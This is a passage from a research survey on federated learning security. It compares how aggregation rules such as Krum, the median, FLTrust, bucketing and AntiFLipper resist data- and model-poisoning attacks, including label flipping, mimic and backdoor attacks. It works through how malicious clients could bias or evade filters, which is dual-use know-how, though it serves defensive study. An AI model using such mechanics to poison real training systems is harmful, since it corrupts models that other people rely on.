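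| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.2 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.1 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| FLAME | 34.2 | 79.2 | 2.4 |

The hypothesis holds for Multi-Krum and FLAME, which reject whole updates. Updates of standard size did serious damage, while the largest did almost none. FLAME lost nearly as much accuracy to the standard updates as a plain average did, as expected when a filter accepts every attacker's update. The trimmed mean and the median lost about the same amount of accuracy at every update size, as the one-parameter calculation predicts for rules whose bias levels off.

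These figures are uncertain. The size test covers one dataset with IID data, and Mouri and colleagues give no error ranges. They also report that the largest updates lower the plain mean's accuracy by only 10 points, which is hard to believe because the plain mean has no protection against large updates. That entry may be the accuracy itself instead of the drop in accuracy, since guessing among ten digits gives 10%. Elsewhere in their results, Fang and colleagues' attack lowers the plain mean's accuracy by exactly 74.35 points in three different experiments, so some figures may be copies.

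### How many clients an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage (2022), argues that such experiments overstate the danger because realistic systems have far fewer malicious clients and sample only a few clients each round. Under those conditions, plain averaging is fairly robust.

The arithmetic supports this if the size of updates is limited. If 20% of clients send values 3.5σ from the honest mean, they bias a plain average by 0.70σ. If one client in a thousand does so, the bias is 0.0035σ. In a system with a million phones, the first attack requires 200,000 of them and the second requires 1,000. Without a limit on update size, a single client can bias the average by any amount.

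Under plain averaging, sampling alone does not reduce an attacker's average influence. If one client in 100 is malicious and the server samples ten per round, the attacker is absent from nine rounds in ten but has a tenth of the weight in the other, so its average influence is still 1%.

Sampling clients also makes filters harder to set. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, each round will include one malicious client on average. But 26% of rounds will include two or more malicious clients, which is too many for a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end.

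Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They tested 10,000 clients with shopping records, 20% of them malicious, and sampled 1% per round. The attack without communication reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 61 points, compared with 43 when 100 clients all took part. For Multi-Krum, the reduction rose from 17 points to 40. Sampling would bring in more than 20 malicious clients in about 44% of rounds, which may explain part of the increase if the server trims only 20 values from each end. Dividing the same records among 10,000 clients would also leave each with only about 16 examples, which would increase the spread of honest updates.

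These results do not refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the malicious share was still 20%. Mouri and colleagues also report that their attack broke several defences on MNIST with a share of only 5%, though that would still be 50,000 phones out of a million. They argue that malware could infect many devices and then work without a central controller, which would remove the cost and risk of coordinating them. Other researchers have proposed fake clients, which are cheaper than hijacked phones but must pass any check that a client is genuine.

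### A test under more realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also criticise the usual assumptions. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients among the ten sampled. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that figure applies to one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients were malicious, the server would pick at least one of them in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

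Their experiments used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and sampled ten per round. The data covered images, text, shopping records and hospital records. In the realistic setting, clients held unequal data, had devices of different speeds and sometimes lost their connection. The idealised setting removed all three conditions, except that one image dataset kept its original division among clients. The server used plain averaging in both settings.

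Backdoor attacks that succeeded almost everywhere in the idealised setting became less reliable in the realistic one. Several still worked well on images and text. On the hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others achieved much less, and adding malicious clients did not always make the attacks more effective. On the shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which would have alerted the operator.

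Chen and colleagues implemented random noise, label flipping and the fitted attacks of Baruch and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, but published only the backdoor results because the others were incomplete. Their study therefore cannot show whether label flipping or fitted updates become less harmful under realistic conditions. They also tested no filters, and changed data, devices and connections together, so the separate effects of these changes are unclear.

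Chen and colleagues' survey of software suggests they left filters out because few platforms offer them. Of 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, 11 listed no defence against poisoning. The other three offered Krum, and two of those also offered Bulyan. Some platforms also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. The server then cannot sort or compare individual updates, so an ordinary outlier filter will not work without further cryptography.

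### Simulated deployment and real attacks

All these experiments simulate deployment by dividing public datasets among artificial clients. Researchers choose how many clients are malicious, so the results show the effect of a given malicious share but not how likely that share is in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Mouri and colleagues disagree largely about what share is realistic, which neither side's simulations can settle. A test with 100 clients also cannot reproduce a phone network in which most devices rarely take part.

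Systems that link hospitals or companies have few enough clients that a simulation can use the same number. In such a system, 20% of clients might be two hospitals out of ten. Mouri and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to breach several well-protected organisations, yet most of their experiments model this kind of system. A hospital could also mislabel its own records, by mistake or on purpose, without any breach.

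None of these studies documents a real poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which malware corrupts the training of Google's Gboard keyboard. The real malware they cite, including Stuxnet and the Android programs Triada and Joker, shows that attackers can take over devices unnoticed, but it did not target federated learning.

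## Trials of remedies, and what they show about the cause

Remedies can also test explanations of why outlier filters fail. If the problem is that honest updates differ too much, making them more alike before filtering should help. If other clients' updates are a poor standard of comparison, comparing each update with a trusted standard should help. If distance between whole updates is the wrong measure, a better measure should help. These tests are rarely conclusive, because most remedies change more than one of these things and most of the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed them.

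### Averaging random groups of updates

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) began by showing that filters can fail even when nobody is attacking. They divided an unbalanced version of MNIST among 20 honest clients. On IID data, Krum, the median and the geometric median came within about a point of the plain mean's 98.8% accuracy. When clients held different digits, the plain mean stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the median to 80.4%.

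They then designed the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the update of one chosen honest client. The malicious updates are therefore no more extreme than the honest one they copy. The table shows percentage accuracy when 5 of the 25 clients are malicious.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
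| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |

The copies did little harm when honest clients agreed, but when they disagreed, the copies gave one client's data six of the 25 votes, and Krum lost more than 50 points. The plain mean, which kept every copy, lost almost nothing. A moderate update is therefore dangerous to these filters mainly when honest clients disagree.

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the filter sees them:

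1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to the group averages.

A typical shuffle of the eight honest clients who sent the integers 1 to 8 might pair 1 with 4, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 5 with 8, which gives averages of 2.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 6.5. The overall average is still 4.5, but the standard deviation has fallen from 2.3 to 1.4.

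Bucketing also helps attackers, because one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average. If two more clients send 100, they land in different pairs eight times out of nine, and two of the five averages are then corrupted, compared with two of the ten original values. With the pairs (1, 4), (3, 6), (5, 8), (2, 100) and (7, 100), the median is 6.5. Without bucketing it is 5.5, which is closer to the honest average of 4.5.

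Karimireddy and colleagues prove that using groups of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but can multiply the malicious share by up to s. The share of malicious inputs the filter can tolerate therefore limits the group size. With 20% of clients malicious, their theorem allows groups of two for the median but no grouping for Krum. At 10%, it allows groups of four for the median and groups of two for Krum.

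An original calculation for one parameter shows which attacks pairing helps against. It assumes that honest values are normally distributed, and that 20% of clients are malicious and all send the same value.

| Distance of the malicious values | Median's bias without bucketing | Median's bias with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 0.32σ | 0.24σ |
| 3.5σ | 0.32σ | 0.54σ |

Averaging values in pairs helps against shifts of less than about 1.4σ because the honest value dilutes the shift. It hurts against larger shifts, including those of the partial-knowledge attack, because the shifted value also corrupts the honest value it is averaged with.

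Bucketing helps more when a minority of clients hold a class. In the earlier example of 100 clients, honest training changes a parameter by 1 on the 20 that hold 7s and by 0 on the rest. The median is 0, so the model learns nothing about 7s from this parameter. If updates are first averaged in groups of five, most groups contain at least one of the 20 clients, and the median of the group averages is 0.2, the same as the honest average. But if a fifth of the clients were malicious, about two thirds of these groups would contain an attacker. Fewer groups would contain one if clients were paired instead, but 64% of pairs would have no client with 7s, so the median would still be 0.

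Karimireddy and colleagues report that combining bucketing with client momentum greatly improves results on non-IID data, against both older attacks and mimic. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested bucketing independently in *Fixing by Mixing* and found that it could not withstand strong existing attacks, including mimic. They attribute this to the shuffle, which reduces the spread of honest updates only on average and can produce a bad grouping in any given round.

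### Averaging nearest neighbours

Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with groups of nearby updates. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies an ordinary filter to the n averages.

In the ten-client example, each value is replaced by the average of the eight values nearest to it, including itself. If the two malicious clients send 100, the eight values nearest to any honest value are the honest ones, so every honest value becomes 4.5. The two malicious values become 29.1, and the filter can remove them without bias because the remaining values are identical. The next table repeats this for less extreme attacks, with ties in distance going to the lower value. The correct result is always 4.5.

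| Malicious values | Median | Median after mixing | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean after mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 and 13 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.98 |
| 6.5 and 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.38 | 5.17 | 5.13 |

Mixing removes the bias that comes from discarding honest values on one side, which accounted for all the error in the first row. It barely reduces the error in the last row, where the malicious values lie among the honest ones and enter nearly every average. This gives some support to the moderate-size hypothesis, because only moderate malicious values still do serious harm once that bias is gone.

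For whole updates, mixing helps Krum most. Under the earlier assumptions of independent, normally distributed parameters, 20 attackers out of 100 could make Krum adopt a shift of up to 1.28σ on every parameter. After mixing, malicious updates shifted by just under 1σ are still closer to each honest update than the other honest updates are, so all 20 enter every average of 80 and bias it by a quarter of the shift, or at most 0.25σ. With a larger shift, the nearest neighbours of honest updates are all honest, and the bias disappears.

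Allouah and colleagues measure a filter by a coefficient κ, where the filter's squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. With 20 attackers out of 100, and ignoring numerical constants, κ is 1.78 for the median and the geometric median, 1.33 for Krum and 0.44 for the trimmed mean. No rule can go below 0.33. Mixing brings the median, the geometric median and Krum down to the same order as this limit. The trimmed mean is already close to it, so this theory gives no reason to expect mixing to improve it much.

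As in Peng and colleagues' theory, even the best rule leaves an error proportional to the spread of honest gradients. If G² is the largest average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, training can end with a squared gradient of up to 4κG², and no method can guarantee less than the order of (f/n)G². This is because the server can't distinguish an honest minority from attackers when the minority is no larger than the number of attackers it allows for. In the example with 7s, if the server allows for 20 attackers, the gradient from each of the 80 clients without 7s is averaged only with those of the other 79, and the median after mixing is still 0.

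Allouah and colleagues report that mixing, used with momentum, clearly outperformed earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they were testing their own method. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) lists random grouping and neighbour averaging among the ways around the theorem on servers without memory. But neither step keeps a record of earlier rounds, so it must be the momentum added in both papers that gets around it.

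### Adding copies of one update

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* also blames honest spread, and argues that the trimmed mean and the median are good enough if the server adds synthetic updates to the clients' real ones. Its method, FoundationFL, works in four steps:

1. For each parameter, the server finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. These form two extreme updates.
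2. It measures each client's distance from both extreme updates and takes the smaller distance as the client's score.
3. It picks the client with the highest score and makes several copies of that client's update.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to the real updates and the copies together.

The copies make the set less varied, so the filter's result moves towards the copied update. Whether the remedy helps depends on which update the server copies. With honest values of 1 to 8 and two malicious values of 100, the median is 5.5 without copies. Five copies of 4 would bring it to 4, which is closer to the correct 4.5. But the extremes are 1 and 100, so the client that sent 8 gets the highest score, and five copies of 8 bring the median to 8.

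The formula also has trouble with random noise in many dimensions. Suppose 20 attackers each send independent noise far larger than the honest updates. The extreme updates then consist almost entirely of noise values. By this report's own calculation, an honest update lies about 1.94√d standard deviations of the noise from each extreme, where d is the number of dimensions, and a malicious update lies about 2.16√d away. The server would therefore copy a malicious update.

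This is hard to reconcile with the reported results, in which FoundationFL significantly outperformed ten other rules across six datasets and 12 attacks. The paper also describes a high score as a sign that a client is malicious, yet its rule picks the client with the highest score. The printed formula may therefore differ from the code used in the experiments.

The threat model assumes a strong attacker who knows the aggregation rule and every client's update but cannot learn the synthetic updates. But the server chooses the synthetic updates by a fixed calculation from the clients' updates, so an attacker with that much knowledge could work out which update the server will copy.

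### A trusted direction

Grouping, mixing and copying all judge clients by other clients. As the earlier impossibility results showed, a server needs outside information to tell some honest minorities from attackers. *FLTrust* (2020) supplies it in the form of a small, clean "root" dataset that the server collects itself. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe the rule:

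1. The server trains the global model on the root dataset, which gives a reference update.
2. It calculates the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and negative for opposing directions.
3. It uses the cosine as the client's trust score, with negative values set to zero.
4. It rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, weighted by trust.

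Rescaling removes the effect of an update's size. If harmful direction is the main cause of failure, this remedy should stop the partial-knowledge attack, and in a simple model it does. Suppose honest training moves each parameter by 0.2σ on average, as in an earlier example, and the server's reference varies as much as a client's update. An honest client's update then has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the reference, because chance variation dominates any single update. The organized attackers, who guess the direction right for 81% of parameters, have a cosine of about −0.1, so they get no weight.

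Attackers whose direction is unrelated to honest training do better. If they send the honest mean plus 0.5σ on every parameter, their cosine is about 0.07, nearly twice an honest client's, because their update contains no random variation. Twenty of them among 100 clients would get almost a third of the total weight. Rescaling would also lengthen their short updates. Together, the extra weight and the rescaling would produce a bias of 0.30σ per parameter, three times the bias under a plain average.

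Label flipping is a different problem because the honest and flipped updates that Jebreel and colleagues compared differed by only 0.41° overall. A cosine over the whole update would therefore give both almost the same trust. The angle is uncertain, but it suggests that a trusted direction needs to focus on the right part of the network.

*FLTrust* claims that its models were as accurate as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large share of clients were attackers who adapted to the method. It leaves stronger attacks to future work. Xiao and colleagues tested the method independently with 40 clients, 30% of them malicious, and 3,000 root examples. Their attacks included label flipping and the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which keep malicious updates within the distances found among honest ones but were not designed to exploit trust scores. Those two attacks harmed the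 existing defences more than the others did. FLTrust still outperformed plain averaging, whereas two methods based on the geometric median could not train effectively. The calculation above may therefore overstate FLTrust's weakness.

FLTrust gives no weight to an honest client whose unusual data push its update more than 90° from the reference. Xiao and colleagues also propose BR-DRAG, which instead rescales each update and blends it with the reference, using more of the reference as the angle between them grows. With their setting, an update at a right angle to the reference becomes half reference, and an exactly opposite one becomes the reference.

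When attackers reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 points more accurate than FLTrust at the two levels of skew tested. Putting FLTrust's trust score into BR-DRAG and leaving the rest unchanged lowered accuracy. This relatively clean comparison suggests that discarding honest clients causes part of FLTrust's shortfall in accuracy. The BR-DRAG paper does not report how many honest clients FLTrust discarded, and it does not test BR-DRAG against an attack designed for it.

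### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

A reference can be biased if the root dataset is incomplete. Xiao and colleagues removed every example of three classes from the root dataset and left the clients' data unchanged. BR-DRAG became less accurate because the reference no longer pointed towards learning those classes. It still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root dataset.

The severity of this test is unclear because the dataset is CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption. The three missing classes were therefore either 3% or 30% of the total.

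Accuracy also fell when the root dataset was smaller or when between 2.5% and 10% of it was corrupted. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. All these trials used an attack called noise injection, which multiplies a client's true update by a random number centred on zero and so reverses it half the time. It is still unknown how a biased reference performs against label flipping, where the missing classes might be the ones under attack.

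A server without its own data may know that some clients are honest. Shrestha and Joshi briefly describe a method that Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed for such partly trusted settings. It uses cosine similarity to compare updates with the output of trusted participants, and the Local Outlier Factor to flag points that lie in sparser regions than their neighbours do. The method assumes that the server has correctly identified trustworthy clients. Those clients would also need data that represent the other clients' data. If three trusted hospitals had similar patients, an honest hospital with different patients could look malicious.

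### Accuracy on held-out data

Some detectors rely less on distance and direction, or don't use them at all. One group uses only the last layer, where the effects of flipped labels are clearest. FLGT (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a trusted direction from the similarities among last-layer updates and rescales suspicious ones, as Shrestha and Joshi explain. Like LFighter, it needs no trusted data, but its standard for judging updates still comes from the clients.

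Another approach is to test each client's model on labelled examples. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much label flipping lowers a client's accuracy in a network intrusion detection system. One of three clients swapped the labels "attack" and "harmless" on part of its data. The accuracy of that client's own model on a shared test set was 99.96% with no labels flipped, 99.82% with 20% flipped, 97.65% with 40% and 84.33% with 60%.

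At 20%, the drop in accuracy is small enough that ordinary differences between clients could hide it. An accuracy check can therefore miss moderate poisoning, just as a distance check misses moderate values. Muallem and colleagues ran a single simulation with random forests, which combine many decision trees by vote, and did not build a detector.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense in which the server calculates each returned model's loss on trusted data. The server sorts the losses into two clusters, starting from the lowest and highest losses, then averages the models in the low-loss cluster and discards the rest. It does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and the method can in principle work with just one honest client.

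They report that, in tests with ten clients, it clearly outperformed the plain mean, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum under label flipping, reversed updates and added noise. The attackers in these tests worked independently and did not adapt to the defence.

The method assumes that the clients' data and the trusted data come from roughly the same distribution. If they don't, it could discard the wrong clients. For example, an honest client with only 3s and 8s may, after long local training, return a model that labels nearly every digit 3 or 8 and gets about 20% of a balanced test right. A flipper that has every digit but swaps 1s and 7s could return a model that gets about 80% right, so the server would keep the flipper and discard the honest client. The method also discards at least one client when all of them are honest, because it always forms two clusters when losses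 differ.

Shrestha and Joshi reduce this risk by comparing each update with the others in the same round. The server applies each update to the global model, measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, and rejects an update only if its change falls far below the median. If the median change were −2 percentage points and the typical spread 1 point, the cut-off would be −5.5 points. The full method also checks each update's direction and length, then weights clients by their record and trims the remaining values.

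They also tested simpler versions, which makes their experiment more useful for finding the cause. One version weights each update only by its held-out accuracy in the current round. It rejects no updates and ignores direction, length and history. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs with 20% label flippers.

| Method | Moderately unequal data | Very unequal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
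| Plain mean | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Weights from held-out accuracy only | 98.4 | 96.5 |
| Full screening | 98.4 | 95.3 |

Using held-out accuracy alone recovered as much as the full method did, and slightly more on very unequal data. The server could now measure whether each update helped, although the outliers were no easier to detect by distance and no malicious update had left the average. This supports the view that filters lack a sound reference point.

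The trimmed mean was a weak baseline here, though. The server sampled ten clients per round and removed only the highest and lowest values, but about 65% of rounds would include two or more label-flipping clients. The trimmed mean's results also had a standard deviation of 28 points between runs on the moderately unequal data. The held-out images came from the same collection as the clients' data, so they represented the task unusually well.

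Even with no attackers, the full method's screening rejected about 10% of honest updates when data were moderately unequal, although accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Under attack on very unequal data, it rejected 23%. Shrestha and Joshi do not say whether the rejected clients were those with rare classes, and they list adaptive attackers as untested.

### Clients' own checks

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for trusted data by having every client report, in each round, the global model's accuracy on the client's own labels. A client that has swapped the labels 1 and 0 will report that a good model misclassifies nearly all of those examples. The server lowers the trust of clients that report below-average accuracy, in proportion to the square of the gap, and weights each client's update by its trust when averaging. It permanently excludes a client after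 six rounds of very low trust.

With 100 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.01. If 40 flip all their labels and the model is 97% accurate on true labels, the average reported accuracy is about 58%. A client that flips its labels and reports almost zero accuracy then receives a penalty of about 0.034, which is enough to remove all its trust in one round.

The experiments used 100 clients on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. In every case, 40% of the clients flipped labels, and the data in the non-IID splits were only mildly unequal. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds.

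| Data | Plain mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | LFighter | AntiFLipper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, IID | 51.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 54.0 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 47.2 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 51.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 44.1 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

Multi-Krum did as well as any specialised defence on the small MNIST network of 21,840 parameters, but it did worse than a plain average on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Jebreel and colleagues found the same contrast and attributed it to the network's size. The median and the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately, lost less on CIFAR-10.

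Some of the smaller gaps between defenses may be noise. AntiFLipper's reported accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 rose from 70.1% to 74.8% when clients tested the model on only a tenth of their data, and that change is larger than the gap between AntiFLipper and LFighter.

In the main runs, AntiFLipper excluded every label-flipping client within 18 rounds and did not exclude any honest clients. It did not use the distance of updates to make these decisions. Rahman and colleagues warn that this result may not hold when clients' data differ more, because an honest client with rare classes or poor labels may also report low accuracy round after round. By the earlier calculation, a client whose accuracy was 32 points below the average would lose all its initial trust in one round.

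The method also works only if clients cannot lie. Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software trains the model, tests it and reports the score, so an attacker can change only the labels. Without that protection, a label-flipping client could report an average score and keep its full weight. They did not test attackers who flip only some of their labels to stay above the threshold. The method also does not defend against the partial-knowledge attack, because the clients in that attack have correct labels and can truthfully report high accuracy.
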